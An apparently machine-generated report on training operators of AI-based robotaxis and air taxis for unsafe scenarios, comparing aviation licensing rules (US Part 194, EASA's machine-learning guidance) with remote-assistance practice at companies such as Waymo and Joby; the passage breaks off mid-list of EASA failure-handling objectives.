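# Training operators of AI-based passenger vehicles and air taxis to handle unsafe operating scenarios

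## The people who operate AI-based passenger vehicles and the scenarios they face

AI-based passenger vehicles are cars and aircraft that carry people while software does some or all of the driving or flying. The two main kinds are the robotaxi, a taxi that can run with nobody at the wheel, and the air taxi, a small aircraft for short trips in and around cities. Most air taxis are eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. US law classifies those that cruise on wings as powered-lift.

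All of these vehicles still depend on people. In this report, an operator is anyone who flies, drives, supervises or assists a vehicle, and the company is the firm that runs the service. Operators matter most in unsafe operating scenarios, where the vehicle's automation may harm passengers or others if no one intervenes. These scenarios are rare, so operators get little practice with them on the job and have to learn most of the skills they need in training.

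Aviation has trained people for rare failures for decades. A professional pilot holds a licence and, for many aircraft, a type rating (an authorisation to fly one specific type), rehearses failures in a simulator, and returns at set intervals for more training and checks. Robotaxi centres have no such tradition, so aviation is the natural standard for comparison. This report excludes driverless metros, which run on closed tracks and pose a narrower problem.

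### Where deployment stands in December 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, leads the US robotaxi market. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it recalled 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, apparently its whole fleet. The fleet had 3,000 vehicles in February. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a Semafor report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The 2026 target looks optimistic with less than a month left.

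The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September, according to Yang (2026), *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*. It opened a commercial service in Zagreb with partners in April and began carrying passengers there in fully driverless tests in September. *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) calls Baidu's Apollo Go China's largest robotaxi operator. Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to Yang (2026), *百度Q3财报*.

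Air taxis are much further behind. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that nobody in the US bought a ticket to fly in an eVTOL (electric vertical takeoff and landing aircraft) in 2026, and that no eVTOL has type certification, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of an aircraft's design. The two leading US developers, Joby and Archer, once aimed to fly their first US passengers in 2025 and now aim for 2027. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) gives a different reason for each delay. Joby is waiting for FAA test pilots, who should start training on its aircraft in the first half of 2027. Archer has not yet flown its aircraft from hover into wingborne flight with a pilot aboard.

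The first Western air taxis will carry pilots and use mostly conventional flight automation, which follows rules written by engineers. Much of the aviation evidence therefore concerns automation in general rather than machine learning. It should apply well to human difficulties, such as staying alert beside a system that nearly always works, but less well to the ways learned systems fail. The European aviation regulator points out in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to specify fully in advance, and that they can be sensitive to a new operating context, poor data or a model update. Someone who supervises a learned system may therefore have to relearn its quirks after an update, whereas a pilot can expect an autopilot's quirks to stay the same from one year to the next.

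Some pilotless aircraft already carry passengers. The Chinese manufacturer EHang holds every certificate that China requires for its two-seat EH216-S, including an operating certificate, and has made more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in the city of Hefei, according to Yan (2026) in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*. It is still not allowed to sell tickets to the public there. Wu (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, reports that EHang attributes the delay in approval to a serious accident in late June involving a piloted light sport aircraft, which made regulators cautious about the whole sector. Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) also dates the regulators' increased caution to the end of June. EHang has also taken the aircraft abroad, and in November it flew Sri Lanka's aviation minister and his deputy over Colombo, according to Xinhua's *Sri Lanka licenses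 Chinese manufacturer to test pilotless air taxi service* (2026).

In the US, Wisk is still testing its autonomous Generation 6 aircraft. *Wisk Aero Opens eVTOL Vertiport at Hollister Airport* (Comoglio, 2026) describes the dedicated site the company opened for it in Hollister, California. Two other American companies tested ground supervision in 2026, each with a safety pilot on board. Reliable Robotics flew an automated Cessna Caravan in Albuquerque with a remote pilot in California. Joby flew a similar aircraft from coast to coast with a ground operator supervising, and AIN reports that, according to the company, the safety pilot touched no controls on the eastbound leg.

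### Five operator roles

The on-board pilot has more information than any other operator. The pilot can see the instruments and the view outside, feel vibration and smell smoke, and can usually take direct control of the aircraft. A fault in a low hover may leave a second or two to respond, while the same fault in cruise may leave several minutes. In either case, the pilot cannot pull over to think, and the battery limits how long the pilot can delay a decision.

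A remote pilot flies or supervises an aircraft with no pilot on board. The remote pilot relies on camera images and data sent over a radio link, and so misses anything a pilot on board would feel or smell unless a sensor detects it. Remote pilots often control the aircraft by commanding a new height, route or landing site and letting the automation fly it. This works when there is a minute or more to decide, but not during a sudden upset close to the ground.

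The safety driver is the closest road equivalent of the on-board pilot. Safety drivers sit in the driver's seat of an automated vehicle under test and take over when needed. They have a full view of the road and ordinary controls, but often only a second or two to use them. Hours may pass between interventions.

Remote drivers perform some or all of the driving in real time from outside the vehicle. They work from video, and delay is a particular problem for them. If the picture takes 250 milliseconds to arrive and the command takes as long to return, the car moves about 2 metres in that half-second at 10 mph and about 14.5 metres at 65 mph, before any allowance for human reaction time. Companies keep remote driving slow. In a letter to US senator Edward Markey, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Tesla said that its remote staff occasionally drive a car at up to 10 mph. It called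 this a last resort for moving a badly placed vehicle without waiting for somebody to reach it.

The remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or new goals but does not drive it. In a typical request, the assistant might look at camera images of a blocked lane and indicate a way round, and the automation then plans and drives the path. Waymo told the senator in its letter that its assistants answer requests from the car rather than passively watching live feeds, and that the car can reject their suggestions. The company reported median one-way delays of about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad.

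In practice, the line between assisting and driving is not entirely clear. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of the company's US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, though Waymo said this had happened only in training. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office (2026) considers that a case examined by federal crash investigators, involving a Waymo car, casts doubt on this. If that doubt is justified, a remote assistant's mistake could itself put people at risk.

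Assistants also serve many vehicles at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The company reported 400,000 rides a week, which is about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. At the same ratio of assistants to vehicles, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 on duty, and several times that number employed to cover all the shifts. The company may hope that better software will let each assistant cover more cars.

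### What the automation can do, and where it stops

Every automated system has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as places, weather, speeds and traffic, in which its makers designed it to work. A robotaxi's domain might include city streets in rain but not in snow. An air taxi's might require a certain visibility and limit the wind at the landing site. Weather limits are much less clear than geographic ones, because a person or an automated system has to judge when rain has become too heavy.

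When an automated road vehicle cannot continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. How safe this is depends on where the vehicle stops. Stopping across a railway crossing or in front of a fire station, rather than at the kerb, creates a new problem. Aircraft have no equivalent state in the air. The closest is landing at a suitable site, which takes time and battery charge, so even a pilotless aircraft must be able to keep flying safely after a failure.

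How much is left to the human also varies by design, and for aviation EASA sorts AI systems into four levels:

- At Level 0, AI gathers or analyses information in the background, with no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision.
- At Level 1, AI assists a person who makes the decision, for instance by suggesting a landing site.
- At Level 2, the system takes decisions or actions itself while a person oversees it.
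- At Level 3, the system operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

The scale applies only to aviation. By analogy, a car with a safety driver sits near Level 2 and a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel near Level 3. An air taxi with purely conventional automation falls outside the scale, however much that automation does. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless the role is workable, which is equally true on the road. It lists training, alerting, override and recovery among the things that make the role workable.

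### Six kinds of unsafe scenario

The six kinds of unsafe scenario below are grouped by what the operator has to recognise. They overlap in real events. For example, a power cut can also take down a data link. The table lists the responses usually available to each role, though a company's design may allow more or fewer.

| Scenario | On-board pilot | Remote pilot | Safety driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
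|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the design domain | Turn back, divert or land early | Command a diversion or landing | Take the wheel and leave the area | Drive the car out slowly | Suggest another route or a stop |
| Announced failure | Follow the checklist; land if necessary | Follow the checklist; choose a landing site | Take over and park | Move the stopped car out of danger | Check where it stopped; send field staff |
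| Silent failure | Disconnect the automation and fly | Override it, if link and design allow | Brake or steer at once | Stop the car, if already watching | Usually nothing until someone raises the alarm |
| Lost or delayed data link | Fly on without outside help | Before loss, set a safe plan; afterwards, alert air traffic control | Drive by hand if the car needs remote help | Stop at the first sign of delay | Give no advice on an old picture; send field staff |
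| Common-cause event | Land before sites fill up | Rank aircraft by urgency | Take over and report | Move the worst-placed cars first | Rank requests by danger; ask for a fleet-wide stop |
| Passenger or first-responder emergency | Land; radio ahead for help | Land; talk to the cabin | Stop; help in person | Clear the way as police direct | Talk to those on the scene; keep the car still |

Vehicles tend to leave their design domain gradually. For example, a robotaxi turns into a street that is starting to flood, or an air taxi that needs good visibility flies towards a bank of fog. The operator has to spot the trend while the vehicle is still within its limits, because the easy options, especially turning back, are gone once it has crossed them. Remote staff may have an advantage here if they can see weather data for the whole city.

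In an announced failure, the system detects the fault and reports it. For example, a car loses a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) and pulls over, or a motor on an air taxi stops and a warning identifies it. The operator has to do little to recognize the failure, but must still work out what the vehicle can no longer do and whether the warning identifies the cause or only a symptom. Checklists suit this kind of scenario well, and it is the easiest of the six to rehearse.

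Silent failure is harder, because the system gives a wrong output or takes a wrong action without warning. Waymo's freeway trouble in 2026 looks like a case of it. The company recalled almost 4,000 cars in June because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The problem came back, and Rivers counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide, in effect removing freeways from the design domain.

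When a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing triggers a request for help, so an assistant who responds only to requests will probably hear about the error from the police or a passenger. In the air, the equivalent might be an altitude reading that is wrong but believable, or a camera-based landing system that lines up with the wrong pad. An operator can catch these failures by noticing that the vehicle is not doing what it should. This requires watching the vehicle and forming an expectation of its correct behavior without relying on the system.

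Delay can be worse than a lost data link, because a blank screen at least shows the operator that the link has failed. A remote driver edging a car out of a junction may see an empty crossing that a pedestrian has since stepped into, and a frozen image of a quiet street looks much like a live one. When a remote pilot loses the link, the aircraft continues with the plan it already has, so the pilot has to make any useful decisions before then. How much delay is too much remains unsettled. Senator Markey's office found that latency differed between companies and concluded that each was setting its own threshold.

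A common-cause event disables or confuses many vehicles at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did to robotaxis when the traffic lights went out. Jamming of satellite navigation over a city could do the same to air taxis. The operator has to recognise when requests share a cause and stop treating each as a separate problem. If one in ten of 3,000 cars sent a request within the same few minutes, 70 assistants would have an average of more than four requests each, and some passengers would wait in bad places.

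Emergencies involving passengers or first responders often begin with something the automation does not measure, such as a passenger collapsing or smoke entering the cabin of an air taxi that has no crew. The operator may learn of the emergency from a voice, a cabin camera or a phone call, and must then deal with frightened people while still attending to the vehicle. Police at the roadside may also need the car to do something it does not do reliably. Waymo's other November recall concerned cars that stopped for an officer's hand signals but did not stay stopped. The company has a specially trained emergency response team in the US for collisions, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require companies to answer a first responder's call within 30 seconds, according to Used Car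 News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*.

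## What aviation requires of air-taxi pilots

US rules for air-taxi pilots have been in force since January 2025, but no American air taxi has been certified yet, so no pilot can qualify on one. The rules adapt a system that regulators developed over decades for airliners and helicopters.

### What each requirement protects against

A licence, or "certificate" in the US, shows that a pilot has general knowledge of subjects such as weather, navigation and air law, and can handle one broad category of aircraft. It protects passengers from someone who can work the controls but cannot judge whether a flight should go ahead. A commercial licence allows paid flying. The highest grade, the airline transport licence, normally requires 1,500 hours of flying in the US.

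The type rating guards against habits carried over from another aircraft. Aviation Week's *Simulation’s Role Expands In eVTOL Training, Development* reports that the pilot pulls the stick back to climb in the air taxi that the Brazilian company Eve is developing. In a hovering helicopter, the same movement sends the aircraft backwards. The US requires a type rating for every powered-lift aircraft, though not for most small aircraft. FAA's *Pilot Training and Certification for Powered-Lift Operations* (Advisory Circular 194-2, 2024) explains that the agency expects powered-lift aircraft to differ significantly in how they operate. For each type, an FAA board identifies the features that need special training.

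The regulator also approves the syllabus. Without that approval, a company short of pilots could cut the course, and an instructor could skip a subject that seemed unimportant.

A qualified simulator lets pilots practise failures that would be too dangerous in flight. The regulator qualifies a simulator by comparing it with data from the real aircraft, because pilots trained on a poor one may learn a response that works only in the simulator. The FAA grades full flight simulators from Level A to Level D, and those at Level C and above must move in every direction. It has no ready-made standards for powered-lift aircraft, so it picks suitable parts of its existing simulator standards for each type under the current US rule, eCFR's *Part 194—Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 120* (2024).

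An independent examiner gives the final test, because an instructor who has spent weeks with a trainee may find it hard to fail them, and a company that has paid for the course wants them to pass. When a company trains its own pilots for powered-lift ratings, Part 194 allows only an FAA inspector, an authorised training-centre evaluator or an FAA-approved designee to test them. Designees often work for the company whose pilots they test, so their independence depends on how closely the FAA watches them. Under FAA rules, a pilot who fails one manoeuvre in a check for a powered-lift rating fails the whole check, whereas in an ordinary company check the pilot can receive extra training and try again during the same check.

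Recurrent checks identify skills that have faded. Part 135, the US set of rules for on-demand and small commuter flights, requires pilots to take a competency check every year. A captain who flies on instruments must also take an instrument check every six months.

Mandatory occurrence reporting helps companies learn from each other's close calls. In the US, companies must tell federal investigators immediately about accidents and certain serious incidents, including a flight-control malfunction. European law covers a wider range of events and gives staff 72 hours to report. Reports are more useful when backed by recorded data, but under the eCFR's text, the US commercial flight-recorder requirements apply to powered-lift only if they have ten or more passenger seats. A four-passenger air taxi isn't covered, so what investigators and trainers can learn from its incidents may depend on what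 the company chooses to record.

### Choosing scenarios from incident data

For much of the jet age, airline pilots practised the same few events at every check, especially an engine failure at take-off. They became very good at handling that failure, partly because they knew it was coming. Competency-based training instead uses each exercise to develop and test the abilities a pilot needs in any situation, such as managing workload or solving problems.

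Evidence-based training uses data to choose the exercises in pilots' recurrent training. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, published a manual for it in 2013, and European airlines may now use it in place of their traditional programme. Analysts gather accident and incident reports, flight-recorder data, observers' notes from normal flights and results from earlier training. For each threat, they estimate how likely it is, how bad the outcome could be and how much training would help. These estimates determine whether a topic comes up at every simulator session, once a year or once every three years. Each airline then adjusts the programme with its own data. If its crews often approach one airport too fast, that approach can go into the next session.

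A session opens with a realistic flight that the crew handles without help, so the instructor can see where they are weak. The crew then practises manoeuvres that need handling skill, and finally works through scenarios in which the instructor can coach.

Examiners grade what they see the pilot do. If the altitude display starts to drift during a descent, for example, an examiner assessing situation awareness checks whether the pilot compares the display with a second source, spots the mismatch early and tells the other pilot what it might mean. The grade, usually from 1 to 5, reflects how many of the expected behaviours the pilot showed, how often, and how safe the result was. Grading behaviour can expose a pilot who landed safely by luck. But two examiners may grade the same flight differently, so airlines have to train their examiners together and compare their marks.

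Very little evidence of this kind exists for air taxis so far. One early source may be the FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, in which companies fly real routes with cargo and equipment before certification. AIN reports that the programme has eight projects across 28 states, and that the FAA will use what it learns from them to write rules. But some of the flights used aircraft that take off from a runway, so those flights provide no evidence about hovering or the transition to wingborne flight.

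The nearest US equivalent of evidence-based training is the Advanced Qualification Program, in which an airline designs training around its own tasks and collects data on how its crews perform. Part 194 requires the program only for commuter services in powered-lift aircraft that need two pilots. Most air taxis in development have one pilot, so their companies can use conventional training and checks. Single-pilot services seem to need the program more, because a lone pilot has nobody to catch a mistake.

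### Upset training as a model for rare, dangerous events

An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight, such as a very steep bank or a stall. In a stall, the wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. Loss of control in flight is among the deadliest kinds of airliner accident, yet most airline pilots will never experience it in service.

In upset prevention and recovery training, pilots first learn how upsets develop and practise noticing the early signs, such as airspeed falling while the autopilot holds altitude. They then learn a short recovery sequence that works for most upsets: take manual control, lower the nose to restore lift, roll the wings level, adjust the power and return to normal flight. The order matters because trying to level the wings or climb before dealing with the stall can make the stall worse.

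Pilots preparing for their first airliner in Europe take an upset-recovery course with at least five hours of theory and three hours of flying in an aeroplane. The flying matters because ordinary simulators cannot reproduce the sustained forces or the fear of a real upset. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in full stalls and upset recovery in simulators. The simulators had to be improved first because older ones were unreliable beyond the point of stall. Air-taxi simulators will need similar work on the transition between hover and wingborne flight.

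The same design would suit other events that an operator may face once in a career, including a robotaxi that suddenly steers the wrong way. The operator learns the early signs, then a short response, and then has to use that response without expecting to. The surprise is the hardest part to arrange, since anyone who books an upset session expects an upset. One solution is to hide the event in a session that appears to be about something else.

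### The US powered-lift rule

Under the older rules, pilots needed hours in powered-lift to earn a rating, but no civil powered-lift was certified and hardly any civilian instructors were rated to teach in one. Part 194 therefore lets a manufacturer's test pilots and instructors qualify first. They train the first instructors at schools and airlines, who then train everyone else. The rule expires on 21 January 2035.

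Most of the shortcuts are open only to pilots who already hold a commercial licence and an instrument rating for aeroplanes or helicopters. These pilots need to add a powered-lift category rating, a powered-lift instrument rating and a type rating. A commercial licence with those ratings is enough for on-demand flights in an electric air taxi with up to nine passenger seats. A scheduled commuter service requires an airline transport licence and 20 hours of operating experience in the model.

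The main hours requirement is 35 hours as pilot in command (the person responsible for the flight) of a powered-lift aircraft. The FAA's final rule, *Integration of Powered-Lift* (2024), cut this from 50 hours but still lets pilots count up to 15 hours in a Level C or better simulator. The minimum time in the aircraft therefore fell from 35 hours to 20. In an approved programme, a trainee can count up to 25 hours flown with an instructor aboard, provided the trainee alone handles the controls.

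The rule also allows for short battery range. The normal cross-country flights for a commercial licence, one by day and one by night, must each cover more than 100 nautical miles. Part 194 lowers the distance to 50 and adds a third flight with landings at several places. The extra landings may be better practice for an air-taxi pilot than the longer distance.

#### Training in an aircraft with one set of controls

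Instructors normally have their own controls, so they can take over when a student makes a dangerous mistake. Joby, Archer and several others designed aircraft with a single pilot station to save weight. The Air Current reports that the FAA's draft rule of June 2023 would have forced them to develop a version with full dual controls, at considerable cost. In joint comments, the US business aviation association and five other trade groups pressed for a timely rule because manufacturers expected commercial flights as early as 2025 (NBAA, 2023).

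The final rule gave companies three ways around the problem. An aircraft can have one control that both people can reach instantly, the FAA can approve a new technical solution case by case, or the pilot can do all the flight training in a simulator. The simulator route has seven steps:

1. The pilot completes ground training and passes a written or oral check.
2. The pilot trains in a Level C or better simulator of the type, then passes a check there on all the required manoeuvres.
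3. The pilot watches an instructor demonstrate those manoeuvres in the real aircraft, within 90 days of the simulator check.
4. The pilot flies them while the instructor watches, with a clear view of the controls and instruments.
5. The pilot flies 20 hours solo, normally within the next 90 days.
6. The pilot takes the practical test, with the instrument tasks in a simulator.
7. The pilot flies another 10 hours under the eye of a fully qualified pilot before carrying passengers.

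The FAA says it raised the solo time to 20 hours because these pilots do all their training in a simulator. Those 20 hours and another 15 in the simulator make up the required 35.

The fourth step is the riskiest because the trainee is flying the aircraft for the first time and the instructor can talk but cannot take over the controls. Its safety depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the aircraft and whether the check in step two was demanding enough. The number of solo hours also overstates how much a trainee has learned about emergencies, because a sensible pilot flying alone will not practise the dangerous ones.

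#### Which emergencies pilots must train for

Part 194 leaves most of the emergency content to the general licensing rules, which include slow flight, stalls and emergency operations, and to the FAA's test standards. Its one detailed list is a refresher that applies only to pilots on the single-control route who need to renew a 90-day permission to fly. The list covers stalls and full recovery, equipment malfunctions, approaches with a simulated engine malfunction, abandoned landings, and approaches and landings with one engine out.

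Even so, the list shows how closely the rule still follows conventional aircraft. Losing one of two engines is a serious emergency, but losing one of six or more motors on an air taxi may be easy to manage. A battery fault or an error in the flight-control software could be much worse. The operating rules in Part 194 use a more suitable idea, a "critical change of thrust", meaning the failure that would most harm performance or handling. Training based on the same idea would suit these aircraft better. The list also omits automation that fails silently, though an instructor could include this under equipment malfunctions.

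Examiners can also leave out tasks that an aircraft cannot perform, but only tasks the FAA has waived for that type. In the FAA's example, pilots of a type that cannot stall would not have to train or test for stalls. However, an aircraft may be unable to stall only while its computers and sensors work, so the FAA should check each waiver against the aircraft's failure modes as well as its normal behaviour.

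### The European rule

The EU calls these machines VTOL-capable aircraft. Under rules adopted in 2024, a pilot with a commercial licence for aeroplanes or helicopters can add a type rating for one of them. The manufacturer proposes the minimum training for the type as part of its operational suitability data, which EASA approves alongside the aircraft.

Both systems begin with experienced pilots and require a rating for each aircraft type. The US also requires a new category rating with a fixed minimum number of hours, whereas Europe adds the type rating to the existing licence and lets the course vary with the aircraft. The European approach should suit unusual designs better, and it can adjust for whether the pilot comes from aeroplanes or helicopters. But it relies heavily on the manufacturer's proposal, and the manufacturer has a commercial interest in a short course. A fixed minimum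 is less tailored, but it is harder for a manufacturer to negotiate down.

The European system is also less complete. EASA has concentrated on certifying the aircraft, and the details of pilot licensing were still developing in early 2026, according to Halldale's *The Simulators Have Arrived*.

### Whether simpler aircraft need less training

A helicopter pilot holds a hover by constantly coordinating a stick, a lever and two pedals, which takes many hours to learn. In most air taxis, computers do that work. The pilot moves a control to command a climb or a turn, and the software controls each motor to produce it. NASA and manufacturers use the term "simplified vehicle operations" for the idea that automation can reduce the skill and knowledge a pilot needs without reducing safety.

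Eve aims to build a machine that "doesn't require special skills", its chief technology officer, Luiz Valentini, told Aviation Week. One control handles every direction of movement, and the software stops the pilot from exceeding safe limits. Joby would like its trainees to hover its aircraft after a few weeks, according to Aviation Week's *How Pilot Training Is Developing*. Joby argues that hovering is simple enough to do safely at that stage and would build confidence. The company would need special permission from the FAA to let trainees do this.

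Many crashes of small aircraft begin with mishandling, and an aircraft that prevents it could save more lives than extra lessons would. Military experience supports this view. The Air Current traces Joby's controls to lessons from the VAAC Harrier, a British research jet, and notes that pilots of the single-seat F-35 fighter go from the simulator to flying solo. But fighter pilots have passed a demanding selection and trained for years on other aircraft, and they have an ejection seat and carry no passengers.

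The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation removes the easy part of a job and leaves people the hard part. People who rarely take control lose the skill, and they then have to take control when something has already gone wrong. A pilot whose aircraft hovers itself every day gets no practice at flying it after a sensor fails and the computers drop some of their protections. Pilots may also not know what the automation does. Before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018, pilots had received no training on the automated function that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

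The training pilots need depends largely on what they can do after a failure. If the aircraft has a degraded mode that must be flown by hand, they need regular practice in it, perhaps more than helicopter pilots need in their aircraft's degraded modes. If it has no such mode, practising manual flying is pointless, and the time should go to recognising failures, choosing a landing site and managing the remaining battery charge. Simpler handling is a better reason to change what pilots practise than to shorten the course, and it is a poor reason to cut recurrent training, since routine flights will do even less to keep emergency skills fresh.

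### How companies were training pilots in 2026

Joby had the most developed programme. Halldale's *eVTOL Training*, published in September 2026, describes two parts. Joby's academy in Watsonville, California, teaches beginners to fly small conventional aeroplanes, and more than 1,000 students have taken its ground course. Training on the air taxi comes later, and for now Joby does all of the initial air-taxi training in-house. According to Aerospace America, the academy costs about $60,000 per pilot, which Joby says is about half the price of many other schools, and trainees can finish in as little as six months.

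Those beginners will not fly air-taxi passengers soon. Joby's president of operations, Bonny Simi, told Halldale that for several years the company will use pilots with thousands of flight hours, mostly from aeroplanes. Some of her team flew military powered-lift aircraft such as the V-22 Osprey and the Harrier. All of Joby's current pilots are test pilots, and some will become instructors. These pilots' experience may make the first years of service look safer than later ones, when less experienced pilots take over.

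Joby received its first simulator, a fixed-base Level 7 training device from the Canadian company CAE, in January 2026. A moving Level C simulator is to follow. Simi told Aviation Week that pilots can do 90 to 95% of the training on the fixed device and that only a "handful of maneuvers" need Level C. However, Part 194 specifies Level C or better for the simulator-only route. Joby would apparently need the FAA to approve an exception, which the rule allows, to count the fixed-base hours towards the ratings.

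The simulators also reproduce city conditions, such as a gust around a particular building that a pilot might not meet in a year of flying. This advantage over training in the aircraft depends on how well the software models the wind, and wind among tall buildings is difficult to model.

Beta Technologies gave its aircraft dual controls, so an instructor can sit beside the trainee and take over. Aviation Week reports that this lets the company use cheaper training devices instead of a full flight simulator before trainees fly solo. The magazine's figures of 50 hours, up to 30 of them in a full simulator, differ from the current text of Part 194, but both leave at least 20 hours in the aircraft. Dual controls are better for practicing emergencies near the ground, because a trainee can make a mistake in the real aircraft and the instructor can correct it.

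Other companies were at an earlier stage. Eve ordered its first Level C simulator in February through a joint venture between CAE and Embraer. Asian Aviation's *EVTOL success depends on pilot training* also lists Etihad Aviation Training among the organisations with new products or programmes.

Wisk's air taxis will have no pilots on board. Remote staff will each supervise several aircraft, though Aerospace America reports that the company has not decided how many. Wisk expects to train these supervisors mainly in simulators. Its human factors manager, Mark Shikerman, argues that simulation suits the job especially well because supervisors watch the same screens in training and in service. Besides matching the equipment, the simulation must reproduce how the aircraft and its data link fail, and how long the supervisor waits between failures.

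#### The gaps that remain

The training press says the most immediate problem is a shortage of aircraft and instructors. Kenneth Swartz, a consultant who has followed the sector since it began, told Halldale that the shortage matters more than the rush to certification. Halldale adds that training standards, syllabuses and teaching materials still vary, and that nobody knows how many pilots have begun training for commercial service.

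According to Halldale, a simulator cannot be fully qualified until the aircraft has its type certificate, because the final data about the aircraft's behaviour become available only then. Yet companies need trained pilots on the day service begins. The FAA can grant an interim Level C qualification, as it did for a Bell 525 helicopter simulator before that aircraft was certified. Pilots who train on an interim device should probably return for a short course if the final data change how the simulator behaves, particularly how it responds to simulated failures.

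In the US, beginners must qualify on aeroplanes or helicopters before they can get an air-taxi licence, so companies compete for experienced pilots, who are already scarce. Training capacity is also limited. Once fully qualified, Joby's two simulators should be able to train up to 250 pilots a year. If an air taxi in daily use needs four or five pilots to cover its shifts, that is enough for 50 to 60 more aircraft a year. Recurrent training for existing pilots will also take up simulator time, which will reduce that number.

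## What aviation's AI rules say about training

Regulators wrote the licensing rules for air taxis with conventional automation in mind. They are dealing with AI separately, and Europe has produced detailed drafts, though none is binding yet. Of these, Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers training the most. It describes what the agency expects to require of AI at Levels 1 and 2, where the system assists a person or acts under a person's oversight.

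Issue 02 covers only models that stop learning before approval. The system operators practise with should therefore behave like the one they later supervise, at least until the company updates it.

### The training provisions of Issue 02

Five provisions bear most directly on training. The "applicant" is the company seeking approval for a system, usually its manufacturer.

| Provision | Who must act | Requirement |
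|---|---|---|
| CO-01 | Applicant | List the end users, their roles and responsibilities, and the training, qualifications and skills the design assumes |
| ET-07 | Applicant | Identify the new skills users need and close any training gaps |
| ET-08 | Applicant | Assess the risk of de-skilling and reduce it through training |
| ORG-07 | Organisation | Adapt its training, including the syllabus, to AI |
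| ORG-08 | Organisation operating the system | Ensure that users' licences and certificates account for AI |

CO-01 is potentially the most useful of these because it requires manufacturers to record their assumptions. If a camera-based landing system is safe only with a pilot who can judge an approach by eye, the manufacturer has to write that down, and the company flying the aircraft can check whether its pilots can do it. EASA also wants manufacturers to describe how people will use the system when it is not performing as expected. Training departments can use this description as a first list of failures to rehearse, but it will cover only those the designers thought of. EASA expects AI to fail in unforeseen ways too, and warns that users may lack the training to recognise cascading failures.

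To teach new skills, EASA suggests comparing the old way of working with the new one, teaching the differences in theory and practice, and then having a mentor support the trainee on the job. Mentoring is easy to arrange in a remote centre, where an experienced colleague can sit at the next desk, but harder in a small air taxi with one set of controls. In either setting, a rare failure is unlikely to happen while the mentor is there.

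EASA asks for practice in a controlled environment, which would usually mean a simulator, and a proficiency test at the end of the programme. Both are meant to counter de-skilling, the loss of skills that automation leaves unused. EASA expects more at Level 2B, where the system makes some decisions with relative independence, than at Level 2A, where the user can check every decision. This seems right, since people get less practice when the system does more. But skills fade in the months after a course, which a test on the last day can't measure, and the objective sets no interval for a repeat.

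ORG-07 and ORG-08 are very general. EASA suggests that the initial course for each licence should cover AI in general, and later training should cover the particular device or environment. Aviation already divides training between the licence and the type rating in much the same way, so existing courses could probably cover AI without a separate AI licence.

EASA also lists topics for awareness training, both initial and recurrent:

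- basic concepts of AI
- the capabilities and levels of AI-based systems
- human factors, including how a system explains its outputs
- interaction between AI systems
- ethics-based assessment
- safety management
- information security
- anything else relevant to the person's post

The audience ranges from designers to top management and includes instructors, examiners and inspectors. Including examiners makes sense because someone who has never seen a learned system fail will struggle to grade a pilot's response. But the list of topics describes a classroom course, and a pilot could pass a written test on all of them without ever seeing a landing system choose the wrong pad.

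### New kinds of human error

The human factors chapter is more useful to a trainer. Airlines already teach crew resource management, which means making good use of all available people, equipment and procedures. EASA proposes a counterpart called human-AI resource management and describes the errors it should address. One is confusion over who does what. For example, a pilot might assume the system is monitoring the battery reserve when that is the pilot's job. Another is accepting a plausible but wrong output without checking it, which EASA expects to become more likely as systems move from giving advice to taking action. People who approve a system's actions all day may also start to press "confirm" by reflex.

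EASA wrote these objectives for designers, but each error would make a good simulator exercise. For example, an instructor could leave responsibility for the battery unclear in the briefing and see whether the pilot asks about it.

When an AI system replaces one of two people, EASA wants companies to revise their procedures so that cross-checking remains at least as effective as before. This is a demanding standard for a single-pilot air taxi. The obvious test is to give pilots wrong answers from the AI in a simulator and count how many they catch.

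EASA's objective on overreliance is the closest these provisions come to a performance standard for operators. EASA accepts reliance on a system as long as the user can still oversee it, and wants manufacturers to verify this in tests. The objective doesn't specify what the user has to catch, how quickly, or how often.

### Why silent failures fall to the operator

Three objectives describe how a system should handle its own failures:

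1. Under HF-31, the system diagnoses the failure and informs the user what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output.
2. Under HF-32, it proposes a solution, such as a backup system or a manual procedure.
3. Under HF-33, it helps to carry out the solution once the user confirms.

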